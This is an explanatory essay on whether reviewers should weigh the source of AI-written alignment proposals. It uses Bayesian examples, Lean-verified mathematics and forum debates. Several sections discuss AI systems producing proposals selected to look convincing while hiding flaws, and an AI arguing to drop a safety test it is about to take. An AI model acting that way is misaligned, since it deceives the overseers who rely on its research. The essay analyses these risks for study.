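# Evaluating AI-generated alignment research: does it matter who wrote the proposal?

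## What is being judged, and what provenance means

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. It concerns a system's aims more than its capabilities. An aligned system may still fail at a task because it lacks the skill, and Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that such a system may help a scammer as faithfully as anyone else.

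Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research. AI systems now write much of the code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. This raises the question of whether reviewers should judge a proposal only by its content or also by where it came from. A proposal here means a suggested alignment method, experiment or argument that nobody has yet adopted.

### Why laboratories want AI systems to do this work

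Few people work on the gravest risks from AI. Transformer estimates that about 100 researchers worked on them full-time when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and roughly six times as many in 2025. Over the same period, AI companies began using their own models to build new ones, so new systems may soon arrive faster than people can check them.

OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, who then co-led the effort, said in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) that the plan was to hand the automated researcher as many alignment tasks as possible and then ask it how to align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Leike now leads a team at Anthropic with a similar ambition. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says the reason is to keep safety research in step as AI begins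 to build itself.

Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and thinks there is "a real shot" at doing it safely. Humans are slow and scarce, and the work may have to happen fast. He also argues that an AI researcher as good as the best human experts should be no harder to build safely than an aligned superintelligence. If people could safely build the superintelligence unaided, they could also safely build the researcher, and then have its help with the rest. He grants that the plan can fail if people cannot evaluate what the researcher produces.

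Price matters too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a report from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the computing cost of one AI researcher at roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) restated the company's aim of safely building an automated AI researcher. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* gives the target date as March 2028. OpenAI already has an "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

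### What an AI-generated proposal looks like

Some proposals resemble a short grant application. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge safety research, and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 such proposals. The example they print has a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

Other proposals specify a training method in enough detail for someone to run it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a "mini-paper" before they trained anything. It explained the motivation, cited at least five works, and described the training objective, data and settings, but contained no results.

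One mini-paper that they print as representative, "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO", concerns sycophancy, here a model's habit of abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. The model to improve was Qwen3.5-2B, a small open one. The method has this model answer a question from a public collection, then appends a stock challenge ("Are you sure? I think it is …"). The same model, under two contrasting instructions, writes one continuation that stands by the answer and one that gives in. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of teaching a model from pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair it minimises

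−log σ( β log [π(held) / π₀(held)] − β log [π(conceded) / π₀(conceded)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original gives to it, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The quantity shrinks as the model comes to favour the steadfast continuation more strongly than the original did.

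The printed version, which Chen and colleagues abridged, doesn't describe any step that checks whether the first answer was right, so the training might also teach the model to defend its mistakes. This objection is equally strong whoever wrote the method.

### Four facts about where a proposal came from

Provenance covers four facts that are easy to confuse. The simplest is whether the author is a person or an AI system, and even that is a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers for comparison. The researchers could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, as long as the concept was their own. In other runs, an AI researcher started from one of these human ideas and could abandon it after a fair try. The proposals in TASTE also derive from human work. Baig and colleagues gave 93 proposals by people to Opus 4.6 and had it work out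 questions that might have prompted them. They then selected some of these questions, added some of their own, and used them to generate the new proposals.

A reader may also know which model wrote the proposal and how its developer trained it. Training leaves habits, so if people rewarded a model for research they found convincing, it has had practice at convincing them. This worry is central to the argument about undetected errors in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

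Provenance also includes the number of drafts and the score used to choose the winner. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of their AI researchers with human ones, the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and they say that taking the maximum of noisy scores biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with independent, normally distributed noise, the top score would on average exceed the methods' true quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. Nobody can work out this inflation from the winning text alone. If the score is a reviewer's approval, the selection also favours errors that the reviewer misses.

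The remaining fact is how the author is related to the system that the proposal concerns. The author may be that system, or may share its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 devised methods for small open models from other developers. In one, though, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model from the same company. Anthropic says it might in future want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

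These facts vary independently, and only some are unique to machines. A person can also write fifty drafts and submit the one that happened to turn out best, or have a career that depends on the result.

### What those facts could change

Provenance does not affect whether a proposal is sound. If a doctoral student and Claude submit identical versions of the rebuttal method, training Qwen3.5-2B with either version will have the same effect, apart from variation due to the random seed.

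A reviewer seldom knows whether a proposal is sound, and has to decide how confident to be. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook, for example, can work through the equations or ask about the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. He observes that there is often good evidence that human colleagues are trying to do good research, and such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. This difference in evidence matters more when the reviewer can settle less by inspecting the work.

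How much to check a proposal is a separate decision, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on confidence in the proposal. Suppose someone proposes dropping a safety test as uninformative. The argument may be good, but a laboratory has more reason to recheck it if it comes from an AI system that is about to take the test than if the same argument comes from an outsider with nothing to gain.

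Reviewers may also rate a proposal differently once they know who wrote it, whether or not they should. It takes experiments to establish whether they do. The scoring sheet alone can introduce expectations about authorship. Baig and colleagues gave their human raters a five-point overall scale on which 1 meant work comparable to a typical language model's output and 5 meant work comparable to a full-time safety researcher's proposal.

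### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

All of this would matter little if reviewers could check every proposal directly, but their ability to do so depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, following an essay by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the training code for the rebuttal method, have clear success criteria that experts agree on.

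A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for what makes an answer right. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, yet people do it well. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise. For example, even if the rebuttal method makes a small model give in less often, someone must still decide what this implies about a far more capable model under pressure, and nobody has a record of getting that kind of question right.

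Such judgements are common in alignment research because nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers instead measure things that stand in for it, called alignment proxies. One is a score on MASK, a benchmark that counts a model as lying when, under pressure, it contradicts a belief it expressed elsewhere. Researchers then have to judge how far a better MASK score indicates greater honesty.

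A developer must eventually combine many such results into one conclusion, which Bowkis and colleagues call the overall safety assessment. It is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so a model that occasionally cheats on a coding test is not necessarily scheming. A developer might combine honesty tests, simulated attacks, measurements of the model's internal workings and a survey of its own staff, and arrive at, say, 98 per cent. The assessment can be a formal document or one expert's opinion. In the research programme the paper sketches, each generation of AI agents helps to produce the assessment of its successor, so the author's relation to the system under study becomes an issue in the most consequential judgement.

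### Why later experience may not correct a mistake

In most sciences a bad judgement does limited harm, because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues conclude from this that expert judgement can fail, but that physics recovers. They find that fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, recover less well.

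The difficulty is worse for alignment, and Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains it as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but can kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Someone training an AI system to make money can move in stages from a simulated trading account to a real one and learn from the losses. Research on making AI more capable gets similar feedback, since a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores. The direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to deploy the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, which would leave no chance to try again.

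Safer tests catch some errors. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine instances of Claude far outperformed human researchers, but the winning method then brought no statistically significant improvement to Anthropic's own production model. That failure did little harm. The mistakes that no safe test would reveal are more worrying, and people can disagree about how many there will be. GriffinIdentifies two sources of disagreement, which are how much we can learn from today's experiments about systems beyond human ability and how smoothly one model leads to the next. If each model differs only a little from the last, evidence about one is a better guide to its successor, and we can correct more mistakes through experience.

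### Three views

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about how to treat a proposal from an AI system. Some take a content-only view, that a reviewer should judge the text, code, data and results regardless of who or what produced them. Others think a proposal's origin remains evidence even after a reviewer has read it closely, because close reading misses some errors. Still others think trust must come first, so a proposal from a system that may itself be under assessment should count for little until people have separate grounds for trusting that system.

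## The view that a proposal should be judged on its content alone

People who hold the content-only view can accept that a proposal's origin is useful evidence before anyone has read it. Their claim is about how useful that evidence remains afterward. If a reviewer has checked every step of an argument and found each one correct, knowing who wrote it seems to add nothing.

### Screening off

Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gives a well-known defence of this idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener with no other information might judge the geologist's statement 90 per cent probable and the boy's 10 per cent. Both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. The geologist now has at best a minor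 advantage, because his reputation mattered as a sign that good arguments existed, and the listener can now see the arguments.

Probability theorists call this screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night leaves the figure at 90, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Arguments and experts form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and good arguments persuade experts, so an expert's belief is a sign of truth only because it is a sign of good arguments. Applied to a research proposal, the claim is

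P(sound | content, source) = P(sound | content)

Here P is the probability a reviewer should assign, and the vertical bar means "given". "Sound" means the method would work as its author claims. "Content" is the text, code, data and results, and "source" is where the proposal came from. In words, a reviewer who has fully assessed the content should not change that probability after learning the source.

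Yudkowsky attaches two conditions to the word "fully". The listener must know enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises", and the case must include everything that supports the conclusion. He adds that nobody meets these conditions completely. A good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a single step can take thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on it, than to the same statement from himself. But he also found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, which the algebra was enough to establish.

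A commenter on the essay added that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. This is a problem for the equation because the reviewer then has only part of the content.

Scientists had a similar rule long before anyone wrote it as an equation. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described "universalism" as one of the norms of science. Under this norm, scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria settled in advance, regardless of the race, nationality, religion, class or personal qualities of whoever makes it. Physicists loyal to the Nazi regime had by then attacked relativity as Jewish. Another of Merton's norms, organised scepticism, requires scientists to scrutinise every claim before accepting it. Under these norms, a proposal from an AI system would therefore get the same scrutiny as one from anyone else.

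### Is judging easier than producing?

The equation helps in practice only if reviewers can get close to a full assessment. The main reason to think they can is that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Leike (2023) called this a general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI. For example, a spectator can see who is winning a match without being able to play, and a customer can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Similarly, computer scientists widely believe that some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike granted exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code, but he claimed that alignment research is not one of them.

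Leike expects people to need AI help to judge alignment research. He sorts tasks into levels. People can reliably judge level-one work by themselves. For level-two work, they need an AI assistant that has learned only from level-one tasks. For example, a person may be unable to find every bug in a large program, but if an assistant points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug. Level-two alignment research would have no flaw that people could confirm once someone pointed it out. At higher levels, one assistant helps people check the work of another.

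In an online exchange about the plan, Leike separated two claims. The stronger one is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least won't accept bad ones. He worries more about accepting bad proposals than rejecting good ones, because a laboratory can make up for lost good proposals by using more computing power. If the stronger claim were true, training a model on human approval could be enough to produce a first automated alignment researcher. Leike thinks it is unlikely to be true, though he isn't certain it will fail for the first systems that can do useful work.

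Leike defends the weak version, that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. In the talk he proposed a way to measure progress towards this kind of help. Researchers take an answer to a real question and plant a subtle flaw in a copy. They then show reviewers one of the two versions at random, and compare how often reviewers find the flaw with and without an assistant. An audience member worried that the assistant might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of mistakes. In earlier work on summaries, Leike and his colleagues found that people spotted more flaws when they also saw critiques written by a model. He described the effect as still fairly subtle, and summaries are much easier to judge than research.

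Leike himself raised the most obvious objection, which is that an AI system has an incentive to produce alignment proposals that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw that is hard to find. He said a core difficulty is knowing which proposals are at a level where people would catch all the flaws. But he also argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, the field would be in trouble anyway, because nobody with a good idea could convince anyone else of it, and everyone would have to come up with it independently.

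This reply is good evidence that researchers can recognise ideas from colleagues who are trying to be understood, but weaker evidence about an author that has practised winning approval, which the next section discusses. The weak version also only compares two abilities. A shopkeeper may be far better at spotting forged banknotes than at forging them and still accept a few. So even if Leike is right, reviewers may fall well short of the full assessment that the equation requires.

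### A reliable test

A commenter in another online discussion argued that outsourcing research requires surprisingly little expertise if success is easy to verify. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket, since anyone could see whether they had landed and come home. The commenter concluded that if people had a reliable way to verify an alignment solution, it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI system produced it, and that without one, people could not trust a solution from either.

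The commenter's example was a prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the contest's standard scenario, an AI system guards a diamond using sensors that a thief might fool. The commenter had ChatGPT propose solutions and then ways to defeat them. If the contest had still been open, the judges could have assessed these entries the same way they assessed entries from people. The commenter did not claim that ChatGPT's ideas were new. Judges can also award a prize to a promising idea without knowing whether it would work, so assessing AI and human entries the same way falls far short of reliably testing the ideas.

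The argument covers cases where a test is reliable and cases where there is no test, but most reviewing falls between the two. Suppose half of author A's proposals and a tenth of author B's are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones from either author. The chance that an accepted proposal is sound then depends on how many unsound ones the reviewer also accepts.

| Unsound proposals that the reviewer accepts | Share of A's accepted proposals that are sound | Share of B's accepted proposals that are sound |
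|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 33% |
| 9 in 10 | 50% | 10% |

In the top row, the source makes no difference, as the commenter argued. In the bottom row, the reviewer accepts sound and unsound proposals at the same rate, so the review adds no information, but A's proposals are still five times as likely to be sound as B's. The claim that people could trust neither without a test is therefore too strong, because a good track record would still be some evidence that a proposal is sound. In the third row, both the review and the source matter.

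Another reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that a single flaw can invalidate an entire argument, and that a partial evaluation may miss it. A careful review that covers nine of ten steps may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds.

Supporters of the content-only view still have a good practical reply, which is to improve the test. If the reviewer in the example accepted only one in a hundred flawed proposals instead of one in five, the gap between the two authors would shrink from 49 percentage points to 8, and she would catch more of both authors' mistakes. But nobody yet has such a test for alignment as a whole, as the commenter conceded. Another participant thought people could verify more by learning more about alignment themselves.

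### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, one part of the assessment, checking the proof, can be complete. In the programming language Lean, someone writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a computer checks that each step follows logically. The result is the same whoever wrote the file. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* noted that a human reader then only has to understand the theorem's statement. For ten results that OpenAI released earlier in 2026, a reader has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

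Ordinary written proofs give readers no such shortcut. Kulkarni (2026) observes in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* that review by people or panels of AI agents makes such proofs more reliable but cannot guarantee that they are correct. Such review is also slow. First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set for AI systems, began with ten research-level problems. OpenAI attempted all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

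The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models together solved perhaps eight of the problems, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports him saying that the models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. When ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three models from university groups took the challenge, the organisers paid expert graders to spend two days together at Harvard. Scientific American reported that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more.

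A computer check removes this labour for the proof itself, but someone must still judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but this valid proof would not settle Goldbach's conjecture.

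A dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's announcement on 26 October 2026 that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics. OpenAI described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the official problem description excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, and that OpenAI hasn't established them. If so, the code may be free of errors and still prove less than the announcement suggested. Lean cannot check whether the formal version agrees with the claims in words. According to a later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists'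 own assessment mainly checked this agreement.

The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and supplied a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the result is true would then rely on an argument that Lean has not checked.

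### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release of proofs, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, all from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others, which had only informal proofs, might contain errors.

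A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2 per cent of the release, but others may contain errors that nobody had found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the work to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority of the manuscripts, which had no Lean proof.

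Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, because "that is how open science works". As the content-only view helps to show, such a list could not make a valid Lean proof less valid. But it could help readers who cannot check every line of the informal proofs to estimate how often the model goes wrong. Even specialists may be among these readers. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their own favourite problems.

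Most alignment proposals resemble the informal manuscripts. Leike told AXRP he would be excited to see some formal verification in a solution for superintelligence, perhaps a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but he didn't know what would be feasible. For the rebuttal method described earlier, someone could in principle prove that the training code computes the printed formula, but nobody knows how to state in Lean that the resulting model is honest. For any formal theorem about the method, a human reader would therefore still have to decide the most important question, which is whether the theorem captures honesty at all.

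### What it costs to reject work for its origin

Even with these limits, judging a proposal by its author alone is unsafe. The 722 manuscripts all came from one model, yet their quality varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other authors. Anyone who accepted or rejected the whole collection because of its origin would have misjudged many of the papers.

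Bauerschmidt's remark also suggests that a text's origin can help an AI system, since OpenAI's name attracted readers to texts that nobody might have opened if they had come from an unknown sender. A reviewer with limited time has to choose what to read, and one who judges on content alone can use the source to make that choice without letting it affect the verdict. But good content can't help a proposal that nobody reads. In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter of mathematical ideas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, then unknown to him. Hardy took the trouble to decipher it, and Ramanujan became one of the great mathematicians of the century.

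AI systems have already produced work that it would have been a mistake to dismiss. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a companion paper. Will Sawin later showed that the number of pairs can grow at least as fast as about n^1.014. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the result has already inspired further work, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so.

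Dismissing a finding because an AI system produced it may do more harm when the finding is a fault in something people rely on. Kulkarni built a research agent called Algorithmist and set it to work on methods for pooling data from many users without exposing any one of them. The agent found that a proof in a 2020 paper was wrong and constructed a counterexample with three items. It also tested the method's code and found that it did not provide the privacy its designers had claimed. A counterexample that small should be easy for a person to check. Someone who dismissed it because a machine had found it would have gone on trusting a privacy guarantee that did not hold. An alignment team could make the same mistake if an AI system showed that a safety test was flawed and nobody looked at the demonstration.

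## The view that origin remains evidence after the proposal has been read

People who hold this view can agree that a reviewer who caught every flaw would not need to know who wrote a proposal. They disagree with the content-only view about reviewers who miss some flaws. When such a reviewer finds no serious flaw in a proposal, how much that should reassure her depends on how often she would miss one that was there. That rate can differ between authors even when their proposals look equally good.

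### What a passed review is worth

Suppose that 50 of 100 proposals contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers pass 45 of the 50 sound ones. If the flaws are ordinary mistakes and reviewers catch 40 of the 50, then 10 flawed proposals also pass, and 18 per cent of the 55 that pass are flawed.

Now suppose that the 100 proposals come from a process that has learned to avoid whatever these reviewers object to. Half are still flawed, but mostly in ways the reviewers overlook, so the reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the flawed proposals. The other 35 pass alongside the 45 sound ones, so 44 per cent of the passed proposals are flawed.

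| Flaws that reviewers catch | Sound proposals passed | Flawed proposals passed | Flawed share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% (ordinary flaws) | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 30% (flaws selected to escape) | 45 | 35 | 44% |

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds of a flaw before × (share of flawed proposals that pass ÷ share of sound proposals that pass)

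In every row, the odds that the proposal is flawed are even before the review. A pass divides those odds by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2) when the flaws are ordinary, but by only about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7) when they are selected. The reviewer may have worked just as hard in both cases. She can't tell which figure applies from a text she has passed, because any flaw still in it is one she missed, so she needs to know something about where the text came from.

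In the earlier example, authors A and B differed in how often they were right, and the reviewer was equally good at catching the mistakes of both. Here the authors are right equally often, but the reviewer's reliability changes with the source. This is easier to overlook, because a reviewer who has learned from years of reading colleagues' work that she catches about four flaws in five may assume she'll do as well with a new kind of author.

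The formula doesn't impose a fixed penalty on machines. If the process that selects against reviewers also produced 80 sound proposals in every 100, then 72 sound and 14 flawed ones would pass review. About 16 per cent of those that passed would be flawed, slightly less than for the ordinary author.

### Selection against the reviewer

A flaw can come to escape a reviewer without anyone designing it to. The simplest way is to keep writing drafts. Suppose an author can't solve a problem, so every draft is flawed, and each has a 2 per cent chance of passing. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 drafts passes is

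1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The reviewer stops 98 per cent of flawed drafts but will probably approve at least one if the author submits 100. With 35 drafts, the chance of an approval is already more than half. To bring the chance for 100 drafts down to 2 per cent, the same as for a single draft now, the reviewer would have to miss only about one flawed draft in 5,000.

The calculation depends on two conditions. First, the drafts can't all share a mistake that the reviewer knows well, because a hundred of them would then have no better chance of getting past her than one. Second, the author has to choose the winner by this reviewer's verdict, or by a test with similar blind spots. A draft chosen by an unrelated test would still have only a 2 per cent chance of getting past her.

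Training can have the same effect without many drafts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. A flaw lowers the model's reward if raters notice it. An overlooked flaw doesn't, and it raises the reward if it makes the answer more convincing. After enough training, even a first draft may reflect a great deal of selection, so a reader who asked only how many drafts there were would underestimate how much selection had taken place.

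None of this requires an author that wants to deceive. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* recalls an older argument from the essay *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, that the danger to a system comes from strong selection for its weak points, whether or not an opponent is doing the selecting. For example, a hospital that relies on one antibiotic may end up with resistant bacteria because the drug kills the others.

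### Counting the proposals that look good

A commenter raised this objection in a 2022 forum discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The post proposed that researchers need not solve alignment once and for all if they could build a system good enough to help them find better methods. The commenter answered that optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. The commenter concluded that when Goodhart's law is the main problem, judging a strategy is not really easier than producing one.

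One reply was that it depends on the field. In mathematics, recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one, while in other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and alignment seems to be somewhere in between. Another comment was that the difference arises because mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have precise formulations of the things they study, which alignment researchers do not yet have. A reply to this was that people can also recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can invent one.

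Another participant illustrated the worry with rough guesses. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English text, 2^200 of these are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. If these guesses were right, a promising-looking proposal picked at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, or roughly 1 in 10^30. Finding a correct one would take another 100 bits of selection, each halving the number of candidates, and selecting further for a promising appearance can't provide those bits.

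A related comment gave a reason to expect such a gap. Each complicated condition that a ten-page document must meet exponentially reduces the number of possible documents that qualify, and being good as well as looking good is one more such condition.

The most probing reply was that the argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that almost everything people write that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. The person replying thought this was only partly true, and preferred to ask how it would go if the research were handed to a sociopathic human, or to someone with somewhat different strengths.

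A count of texts leaves out the author. It gives the probability that a proposal is correct only if the author picks at random among everything that looks promising, and no author does. For a real author,

P(correct | looks promising) = P(author writes a proposal that looks promising and is correct) ÷ P(author writes one that looks promising)

If one in ten of someone's promising proposals is correct, a promising proposal from her has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, however many bad ones she could have written but didn't. The participant who supplied the numbers had allowed for this, saying that people who are trying to find the truth reach only a tiny part of the 2^200 persuasive ideas, and that most of the ideas they reach are correct. So the count suggests that a promising appearance is weak evidence by itself, and that people who trust a promising proposal rely heavily on the process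 that produced it, but it does not establish that nearly all AI proposals are wrong.

A defender of the counting argument tried to identify what human authors have that AI systems may lack. A person who writes a proposal can observe her own reasoning as well as the result, and if she explains it well, informed readers can follow it too. A person would also find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. An AI system's actual process may be so unlike human reasoning that it would find it easier to write out a line of thought people can follow than to reason that way itself.

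The two sides then agreed on where they differed. The defender's position seemed to imply that judging is no easier than producing until the judge is almost perfect, and the opponent thought this was obviously wrong. The example of the 100 proposals supports the opponent. When reviewers go from catching 30 per cent of the flaws to 80 per cent, the flawed share of what they pass falls from 44 to 18 per cent, even though they are still far from perfect.

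### Longer scrutiny

Someone else asked whether the 2^200 proposals were supposed to persuade, for example, a top researcher who had studied one for a week or a person giving a quick rating during training. The writer replied that the number probably shrinks with more time, if people can always find the truth eventually, and guessed at 2^300 persuasive proposals for a quick rating in training, 2^250 after a top researcher has thought for a day, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. The writer thought the core point still applied, because with 2^100 correct proposals, five years of thought would leave about 10^15 persuasive failures for every success.

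A participant on the other side expected scrutiny to be much more effective. They argued that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but that good work soon becomes the easier way to succeed in a long one, where equally well-informed critics can point out holes. How soon depends, in their view, on the kind of work.

The invented exponents can't settle this, but the distinction between quick and slow review is useful. Training needs a great many ratings, so most of them have to be quick, and a model trained on them has been trained to satisfy hurried raters. A critic who later spends a month on one proposal may find flaws the raters had no time to find. The model was not trained to win her approval, so her approval is stronger evidence than another quick rating. It would become somewhat weaker evidence if the laboratory used her verdicts in further training.

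### Honest mistakes

Leike's defence, that the field would be in trouble anyway if nobody could recognise a good idea, also came up in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The reply was that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but probably nobody has selected them to look secure when they are not. Researchers who accept a colleague's idea rely partly on the colleague's good faith, even if they couldn't have told a safe proposal from an unsafe one. So the fact that researchers persuade each other doesn't show that they could judge the same texts without that trust.

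Another participant saw the opposite problem, that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. An opposing commenter replied that it is easier to recognise a good cipher or an attack than to devise one, although people often make mistakes. The participant answered that cryptographers spent a long time discovering the attacks a good cipher must withstand, and that using this knowledge to design the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher widely considered secure, took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Even so, nobody has proved that AES is secure.

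They may both be right, because they count different kinds of effort. One compares the effort of a single judgment with that of a single design, while the other also counts the decades a field spent learning how to judge. Alignment is a young field, so a reviewer of the rebuttal method described earlier has no long list of known failures to check it against.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about how easy it generally is to verify that something is good. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed. An awkward desk, for example, gives him a sore neck hours later, and he has to work out why. Such faults can persist without manufacturers cheating anybody, because a company gains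 nothing by fixing a fault that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment work delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

A commenter objected that this confuses the claim that verifying is easy with the claim that it is easier than producing. A chair with a hidden fault may still be better than one the buyer could have made. Wentworth answered that many properties of a product may be easy to verify, but if even one is both hard to verify and necessary for people to survive an AI system, they can't safely leave that property to others. The commenter's argument is a good reason to keep buying chairs, but it applies to alignment only to the extent that people could survive the hidden faults.

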